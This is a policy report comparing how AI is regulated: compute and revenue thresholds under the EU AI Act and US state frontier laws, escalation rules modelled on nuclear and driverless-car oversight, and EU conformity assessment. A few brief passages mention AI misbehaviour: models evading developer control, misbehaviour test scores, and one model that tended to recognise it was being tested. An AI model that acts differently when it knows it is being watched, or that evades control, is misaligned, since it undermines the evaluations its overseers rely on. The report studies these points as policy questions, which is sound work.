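Spending also covers work that a count of one model's training computation leaves out. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. But Epoch puts their total spending on such computation at $216 million and $141 million respectively, so they probably would not have met even Anthropic's spending test.

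| | Compute | Size test | Effect of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may contest |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Basic duties for every frontier developer, more for large ones |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | All of the proposed duties |

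### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The baseline duties in California and New York concern disclosure. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models' weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model acts in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York will require large developers to publish safety protocols from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier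 AI Models* (2026).

Developers must also report serious safety incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York gives them 72 hours and California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. Illinois also allows 72 hours. Its framework duty and yearly outside audit begin only in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all three states.

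AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A weakness is that developers largely write the standards they must meet. Most of these duties are close to self-declaration, though false statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful.

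### Do the most capable models exceed 10^26?

All of these state duties depend on a model passing 10^26 operations, and fewer models do so than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to an OpenAI proposal on how to slow AI development. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and many took far less (Kaplan, 2026).

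"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic did not name them, so these figures don't show which Claude models fall outside the state laws. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

A model's tier also depends on how its training operations are counted. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which the state laws also count. It is less clear whether the figures for a model built on an earlier one include the earlier model's training. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 7 × 10^25 to turn it into a successor. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but state law adds them together. The successor is therefore a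 frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while a model trained from scratch with 7 × 10^25 would not be.

Some duties do not apply to a Claude model below the threshold, even if another model makes Anthropic a large frontier developer. In the Illinois text, the safety framework and the reports published at release apply only to frontier models. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

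Kaplan also expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company that did this, and did not build its models on one another, would have no frontier model in the legal sense and so no duties under any of the three laws. The EU threshold is lower, at 10^25, but some models that took "far less" than 10^26 could fall below it too.

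Kaplan attributes the change to better algorithms but still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This supports measuring a company's whole research effort, as Anthropic's spending test does, and weakens the case for relying on the computation count for a single model.

### Measured capability

A regulator could instead test what a model can do, since measures taken during training can be misleading. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's combined index of capability, 149 against 137, as 机器之心 reports. A limit set between the two losses would therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the more capable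 model.

Developers already sort their own models by capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies name dangerous abilities and then test for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

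*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems by expected harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. Each tier would correspond to a combination of the probability and severity of harm. In the paper's example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Each tier would require particular safeguards, and a system whose risk remained unacceptable despite them should not go into use. The developer would classify a model repeatedly, from before training (using a forecast of its abilities) until after release.

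Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits this method best. Companies already report attacks, so there is a baseline, and small harms from AI will probably appear before large ones. For a risk such as losing control of an AI system, the estimates may be too uncertain to use. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and experts put its yearly probability between 0.01% and 1%. The expected harm is then between $1 million and $100 million a year, a range that could span several tiers. For such risks, they would use written scenarios. The full scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. Where that isn't possible either, they would sort systems by capability alone.

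A capability threshold is harder to write into a statute than a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations. A court can apply a number, but a rule about models that "could help a novice make a weapon" also needs an agreed test, a pass mark and someone competent to run the test. The result is available only after training, when the company may already be using the model internally. The test also shows only the minimum a model can do, since the model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly, and it may be able to do more with better tools.

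The tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score no longer gives an upper limit on its abilities. This is a problem for developers too, who justify releases partly by arguing that the risk is below some upper limit, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes.

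The state laws therefore use compute to decide who is covered and leave judgments about capability to the company. The Illinois law requires each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so two developers with equally dangerous models could put them in different tiers. Caputo and colleagues describe how much risk is acceptable as a political question that governments have so far left to the companies.

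### Gaming the thresholds, and who may move them

Companies can benefit from staying just below any threshold. Under the AI Act, a provider can describe its product as a tool that only prepares documents for a recruiter, knowing that recruiters will let it decide. Under a compute threshold, it can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Revenue is harder to manipulate because the states count affiliates' revenue too, so moving the AI work to a subsidiary does not help.

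Kaplan argues that pretraining loss would be especially easy to game. A developer could make the loss look worse by changing the last phase of training, at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. The developer could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making its product worse or lying, and an auditor could catch the lie. This argument is convincing for general ability but less so for dangerous abilities. Few customers would mind if a model did badly on questions about pathogens, so a developer could test that ability half-heartedly without losing business.

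A threshold may also push developers towards riskier methods. Kaplan expects that if a law limited only pretraining, companies would use smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify mistakes in how they reward a model. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

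Someone has to be able to revise the rules as developers adapt and algorithms improve. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold and add uses to Annex III within its eight areas, unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects. Adding a new area requires an amendment to the Act. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with limits on its discretion. In California and Illinois, agencies can only recommend changes to the legislature. States also have some leeway in how they apply their laws. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues, identifies which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

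Illinois's first recommendations are due by January 2029, two and a half years after its legislature passed the bill. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 by then, which is below even the EU's threshold.

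## What moves a company or product to stricter or lighter supervision?

After the initial sorting, an escalation rule adjusts supervision based on a company's accidents, near misses and inspection results, and on how it reacts when someone points out a fault. AI laws contain few such rules so far, but US nuclear inspectors and California's regulator of driverless cars have years of experience with them.

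### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the best-known theory of escalation, the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base, where it tries to persuade a company to fix a problem. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning, then imposes penalties, and at the top it suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures once the company cooperates. Each higher layer is narrower because fewer companies should reach it.

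The strategy resembles "tit for tat" in game theory, where a player starts by cooperating, punishes a refusal to cooperate, and then forgives. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article on how the public reacts to enforcement, calls this approach arguably the most influential enforcement model of recent years.

Persuasion takes few resources, and a company is more likely to admit a fault to an inspector who doesn't fine it on the spot. But persuasion works on an unwilling company only if refusing can lead to a harsher sanction. Suppose a repair costs $5 million, the fine for not making it is $1 million, and losing the licence would cost the company $200 million. If the fine were the only sanction, the company would pay it and skip the repair. If refusing also carries a chance p of losing the licence, the company saves money by making the repair when 1 + 200p > 5, or when p is above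 2%. So the regulator rarely has to revoke a licence, provided companies believe that it might.

The middle layers help make that threat believable. A regulator whose only penalty is to shut a company down is unlikely to use it over a late report, and the company knows this. With a range of penalties, the regulator always has a next step proportionate to the latest refusal.

Regulators may never escalate, though, because they lack the staff to follow up a warning or depend on the industry for information. The top sanction can also hurt the public, since closing a power station takes away electricity and withdrawing a widely used AI model would disrupt businesses built on it. In the example, a company that has never seen a licence revoked may put p well below 2%, and then the lower layers stop working too. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department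 whose inflexible deployment of staff made it less able to adjust its inspections. They argue that regulators should respond to their own performance as well as to the behaviour of companies.

The evidence that pyramids work is encouraging but indirect. On his website, Braithwaite lists several studies supporting them, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues. That review supports mixing several kinds of intervention, which fits the theory, but regulators can mix interventions without arranging them in a pyramid. Gunningham (2023) counts responsive regulation as one of seven strategies in the literature and notes that they are often compatible. For example, a regulator can first sort companies by risk, then move up the pyramid within each group.

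### How US nuclear inspection escalates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Under this process, the NRC decides in advance which results lead to which response, whereas the pyramid leaves each step to the regulator's judgment.

Every reactor gets baseline inspection, however good its record. Each quarter the NRC combines its inspectors' findings with nearly two dozen performance indicators that plant owners submit, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), a compilation of every reactor's results by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns and turns from green to white if a reactor has more than three per 7,000 hours of operation.

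Inspection findings also get a colour. Where the NRC can calculate the risk, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Increase in yearly probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

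The NRC designed the system so that crossing a threshold means about the same thing whether the result comes from an indicator or an inspection. It can therefore use both to place each reactor in one of five columns in a single table, the Action Matrix.

| Column | Typical reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | One or two white results | Supplemental inspection 95001 |
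| 3 | One yellow result, or three white ones in the same area of safety | Supplemental inspection 95002 |
| 4 | A red result, several yellow ones, or a serious weakness that persists | Supplemental inspection 95003 and attention from headquarters |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The reactor may not operate |

Supplemental inspections are added to the baseline and widen at each step. In a 95001 inspection, the NRC checks that the owner has dealt with the white issue promptly and in a way that stops it from recurring. At the next level, under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), inspectors assess for themselves whether the same fault or underlying cause exists elsewhere in the plant. If a valve failed because of poor maintenance, for example, they check whether the maintenance team has neglected anything else.

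A 95003 inspection covers the owner's performance more broadly and also examines the regulator. The NRC tells its inspectors to check whether the oversight process detected the plant's decline and responded properly before the plant reached Column 4, which is the kind of self-examination Baldwin and Black recommend. If performance is still unacceptable, the NRC can order a shutdown. It can also order one before a reactor has passed through the columns.

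### One plant's way up and down

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona has three reactors. In 2004 it emerged that pipes meant to supply water to the emergency cooling pumps contained air, which could have made the pumps fail in an accident. The NRC rated the fault yellow, which put the reactors in Column 3. In 2006 an emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 twice started without producing electricity, and early in 2007 the NRC gave that a white rating. A white finding on its own leads to Column 2, but Unit 3 went to Column 4 because the yellow finding was still open.

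The NRC carried out the 95003 inspection at Palo Verde in late 2007 and had the owner commit to an improvement programme. The plant returned to baseline inspection in March 2009. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group often critical of the NRC, calls Palo Verde a success story, although all three reactors had spent more than four years of the decade under heavier oversight.

The group's review of the first ten years is much less favourable overall. Nearly 20% of reactors spent at least 40% of the decade outside the best column. The group concludes that neither this process nor the one before it was effective, because good oversight should detect a decline early and correct it quickly. The figures are better evidence of slow correction than of late detection, since the NRC did notice that these reactors were performing badly, but they still didn't recover quickly.

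Regulators can also fail to detect problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had rated the plant a good performer. Indicators cover only the problems their designers thought to measure, so the NRC still needs inspectors who look around the plant.

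In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. He gave the agency nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, a deadline that fell in November 2026. Until then a good record had exempted a reactor from supplemental inspections but not from baseline inspections. Cutting baseline inspections for every reactor is different, because they also produce the findings that move a plant to a higher column.

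### How California lets driverless cars earn freedom

A licensed reactor starts with the lightest oversight in the matrix and moves to stricter levels if its results are poor. A driverless car in California starts under the strictest oversight, and its manufacturer earns more freedom by providing evidence. Regulators can stage a release inside a sandbox in a similar way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules from April 2026, a manufacturer of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each of the two testing stages, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles. Companies that carry paying passengers also need approval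 from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, requires the safety case to cover the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation, among other things. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review the safety case. The manufacturer must prove that it can pay damages, which partly addresses the problem in Shavell's model that companies can cause more harm than they can pay for.

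Permission covers only a defined set of conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. To make certain changes to these conditions, a company with a deployment permit must update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles.

The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per million miles, the chance of driving m million miles without one is e^(−rm). Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same rate would have a 69% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than human drivers, a company would need about 800,000 miles without one. The requirement can screen out very bad systems, since a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 2%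 chance of a clean record over 100,000 miles. But the test is weaker in practice than these figures suggest, because a safety driver will prevent some crashes during the first half of the miles. To detect smaller differences in safety, the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after release.

### Cruise

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. California's DMV halved that number in August after one of the cars collided with a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On 2 October another Cruise car was in a crash that seriously injured a pedestrian. A human driver hit her first, and the Cruise car then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

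On 24 October, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. KQED reported that one reason was the company's failure to disclose full details of the collision. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV wrote, "There is no set time for a suspension." According to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023), Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, and the DMV told the company what it would have to do to get the other permits back.

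In effect, Cruise dropped from the third stage to the first in a day. It never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The case shows that a regulator can use the top of the pyramid against a large company. It also gave other companies good reason to take a request for information seriously.

### Waymo

The DMV's action against Waymo three years later was narrower. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July.

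On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the ban covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

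*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because a problem kept recurring despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo says an incident on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. The company may still carry passengers on California's city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. To have the freeway ban lifted, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

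Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82% below the company's estimate for human drivers on the same mix of streets. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower than for human drivers.

There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. Waymo produced them itself, though from crash reports that federal law requires. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but the reduction would be roughly 74% without it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who points out that the software and vehicles keep changing, so past results may not apply to today's cars.

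Independent researchers have found similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The cars often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to injure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

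For the DMV's decision, however, the most important limitation is that neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's benchmark excludes them, and its driverless cars did not use them during the period the IIHS studied. The good record on city streets therefore doesn't show whether the cars are safe in a freeway work zone.

An average can also hide a shared fault. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars that run the same software can all make the same one, as the three cars on Route 101 may have done. The DMV therefore had reason to act on near misses instead of waiting for a car to hit a road worker. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway, the ban puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will now travel with a human driver instead. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this.

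### What an escalation rule needs

These cases suggest four requirements. First, the regulator should fix at least some indicators in advance, so that companies know what will bring closer supervision and can't easily lobby their way out of it. The NRC does this in detail. California fixes the test mileage in advance, but its main grounds for refusing or revoking a permit are less exact. Covington (2026), a law firm, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". The undefined term lets the DMV respond to hazards that nobody predicted, but leaves companies unsure how many incidents are too many. A regulator of AI would probably need both fixed indicators and this kind of discretion, because AI has no accepted measure like the probability of core damage in a nuclear reactor.

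Reporting has to be mandatory and has to cover both incidents and how much the product is used. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and the other companies did not volunteer their mileage. California's new rules require both. For AI models, ten incidents in a million conversations would be a much higher rate than ten in a billion.

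Escalation also gives companies a reason to hide bad news. Regulators can partly counter this by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident, as the DMV's treatment of Cruise suggests. They can also get information from sources besides the company. Since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

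A company under stricter supervision gains little by improving unless that can earn it lighter supervision. The NRC makes this change depend on specific inspections. The DMV told both Cruise and Waymo what they had to show, but set no date. An open-ended suspension makes sense while the fault remains, though a deadline for the regulator to review new evidence would stop it from lasting longer than necessary.

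The regulator must also be able to act quickly, preferably with options between a warning and a total ban. The April 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. Such limits disrupt the public less than a full suspension, so the regulator is more likely to use them. An equivalent for AI might be switching off one capability or limiting a model to customers whose identity the developer has checked. Neither would work for a model whose weights are already public.

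Current AI laws meet only some of these requirements:

| | Indicators fixed in advance | Mandatory reporting | Route back down | Power to act quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes, through inspection | Yes, up to shutdown |
| California driverless cars | Partly | Yes, including miles driven | Yes, but with no timetable | Yes |
| EU AI Act | For initial sorting, not for a company's record | Serious incidents | Partly: a provider can ask for its model's systemic-risk status to be reassessed | Yes, authorities can restrict or withdraw a product |
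| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No, developers set their own risk thresholds | Serious incidents | No tiers based on record | No licence to suspend |

The EU comes closest, since its authorities can act against a particular system or model without first imposing a fine. But the Act has no equivalent of the Action Matrix, so no set number of failures automatically brings more inspections. Each authority decides whether a poor record leads to closer supervision.

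The New York and Illinois laws do not tie the amount of checking to a developer's record. New York's maximum fine rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, but this changes only the penalty. When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a large developer with a string of incidents will face the same yearly audit as one with none. The states already require most of the reports that a stricter rule would use. A legislature could, for example, require an unscheduled outside audit after two late incident reports in a year, and return the developer to the normal cycle if the result is clean.

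## How does certification before release work for AI systems?

Escalation depends on a company's record, but a new product doesn't have one yet. The EU therefore requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show, before the first sale, that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. This process is called a conformity assessment. Suppose a company has developed software that ranks job applicants. Annex III of the Act lists this use as high-risk, and because the software profiles people, the company can't claim that the software poses no significant risk. The company will have to take the following steps once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

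### From risk assessment to CE marking

The company starts by identifying how its software could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The company has to reduce these risks and test the result. The legal text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*, requires tests before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The company might require the software to shortlist at least 95% of suitable applicants, but the Act itself sets no figure.

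Training and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, according to the law firm CMS. To find out whether the software gives disabled applicants lower scores, the company may need health data, which EU law specially protects. The amended Act permits this use only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and the company must delete the health data once it has corrected the bias.

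The company also writes technical documentation showing how the AI system meets each requirement, and sets up a quality management system, with procedures for testing, data handling, incidents and the like. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

Terms such as "sufficiently representative" are vague, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to turn them into technical instructions. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but if they do, authorities presume that their systems meet the requirements it covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The Commission can also issue "common specifications" to fill gaps in the standards.

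The company then assesses this software using a procedure called internal control, which is set out in *Annex VI*, DATUREX's copy of that part of the Act. The company confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system, as listed in *Article 16 obligations of providers of high risk AI systems*. If the marking can't go on the software, it goes on the packaging or accompanying documents.

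After the sale, the company must collect and review information on how the system performs in use, and report serious incidents. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an online copy of the original law, defines these incidents to include violations of fundamental rights, so discrimination against applicants can count even if nobody is physically harmed.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, if the company adapts its software to choose which employees to dismiss, it has to repeat the procedure. Software that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the company specified and documented in advance. This exception makes the first assessment more important, because the company has to predict how the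 software will change.

### Who needs an outside assessor?

Nobody outside the company has had to examine the software by the time it goes on sale. Many descriptions of the Act wrongly state that every high-risk system needs a notified body, and *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide on an independent website, calls the point "widely misstated". The actual rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amendments of July 2026:

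| High-risk system | Is an outside assessment compulsory? |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | No, the provider assesses the system itself |
| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | Only if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | It depends on the safety law for that product |
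| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | The AI Act's procedure does not apply, and the law for that product decides |

Even in the third row, some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains AI keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

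In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act's link to product law creates a gap. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of certifiers. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, so exempting the product from that assessment also removes its AI from the high-risk tier. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt, including software that informs treatment decisions where a mistake could kill the patient.

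Jacobs and colleagues also argue that an assessor should examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it, because an assessor can learn little from a single inspection of a system that changes or that nobody fully understands. Under the original Act, a notified body could sometimes approve a product without checking the provider's quality management system. The Commission's draft amendment would have required that check but dropped the separate examination of the AI system, so some assessments could have covered only the organisation. The final text requires both and adds continuing surveillance of the quality management system.

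Internal control has no such surveillance. The provider of the job-applicant software checks its quality management system once, whereas the manufacturer of a lift with an AI safety component can expect repeat visits from a notified body. This difference makes sense if the main concern is physical injury, but it is harder to defend for unfair treatment, which applicants may never notice.

The Commission can require outside assessment for other Annex III uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

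### Why the main dates moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the start of the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were originally due to apply.

One reason was the lack of standards. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month.

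Member states were also late in setting up the authorities that designate notified bodies. Without standards or common specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body, so the delay in standards increased demand for assessors when few were available. As a stopgap, notified bodies for other products may assess the AI in those products if authorities have already checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

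The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said the postponement would prevent legal uncertainty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. In her view, the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

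Some delay was probably unavoidable, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards and, in some cases, without an available assessor. Raposo's criticism is too strong for AI in products, where the amendments changed who checks what. It fits the job-applicant software better, since the provider's main duties have barely changed but start 16 months later. The standards may still not be ready by the new dates.

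The postponement also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the company releases its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Frequent changes to most commercial software will limit the exemption, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to delay significant improvements.

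### China's security assessment and filing

China doesn't have a single AI law like the EU's. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a set of separate regulations. Rules from 2022 require companies to file certain recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes", meaning services that could influence public opinion. The measures also require services to follow "core socialist values".

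China sorts AI services mainly by their potential political influence, while the EU sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people's safety or rights. A public chatbot needs a security assessment in China but is usually not high-risk in the EU. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU but probably needs no security assessment in China if only employers use it.

The company carries out or commissions the assessment and submits the results with its filing. In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because officials can test the service themselves and ask for changes before they accept it. For public chatbots, this process is a stronger check before release than the EU's internal control, though part of its purpose is censorship.

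China has also been more willing to set numerical thresholds. Guidance from its cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 told companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. The pass rate is easy to check, but it allows up to 100 unacceptable answers per 1,000, and companies build their own question banks.

### Certifying the company's procedures

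Companies can also get a voluntary certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. The certifier checks, for example, whether the company assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns someone to deal with them and corrects problems that its own audits find. Certificates usually last three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year.

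The certificate covers a company's process, not the safety of its products. The auditor might confirm that the company tests its software for bias before every release and keeps the results, without repeating the test or judging its quality. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore sell products that differ greatly in safety. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a certifier accredited only for management systems isn't competent to assess technical systems. The EU therefore requires such a certifier to have product knowledge as well when it acts as a notified body.

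An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It can still help a buyer, because yearly audits may reveal that a company has stopped following its procedures, which the one-time check under internal control would miss.

### What can a test before release prove?

Certifying a system's behavior is harder than certifying procedures. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) compared 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

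Part of the problem is defining a failure. This is fairly simple for an automatic braking system, because the car either brakes for a pedestrian or it doesn't. It is harder for software that ranks job applicants, because experienced recruiters may disagree about who belongs on the shortlist.

A model could also pass a safety test and then fail the same test after a trivial change, such as different punctuation. In work cited by Levy and Perl, Stanovsky and colleagues made minor changes to the wording or format of harmful requests, and leading language models switched between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases.

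Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

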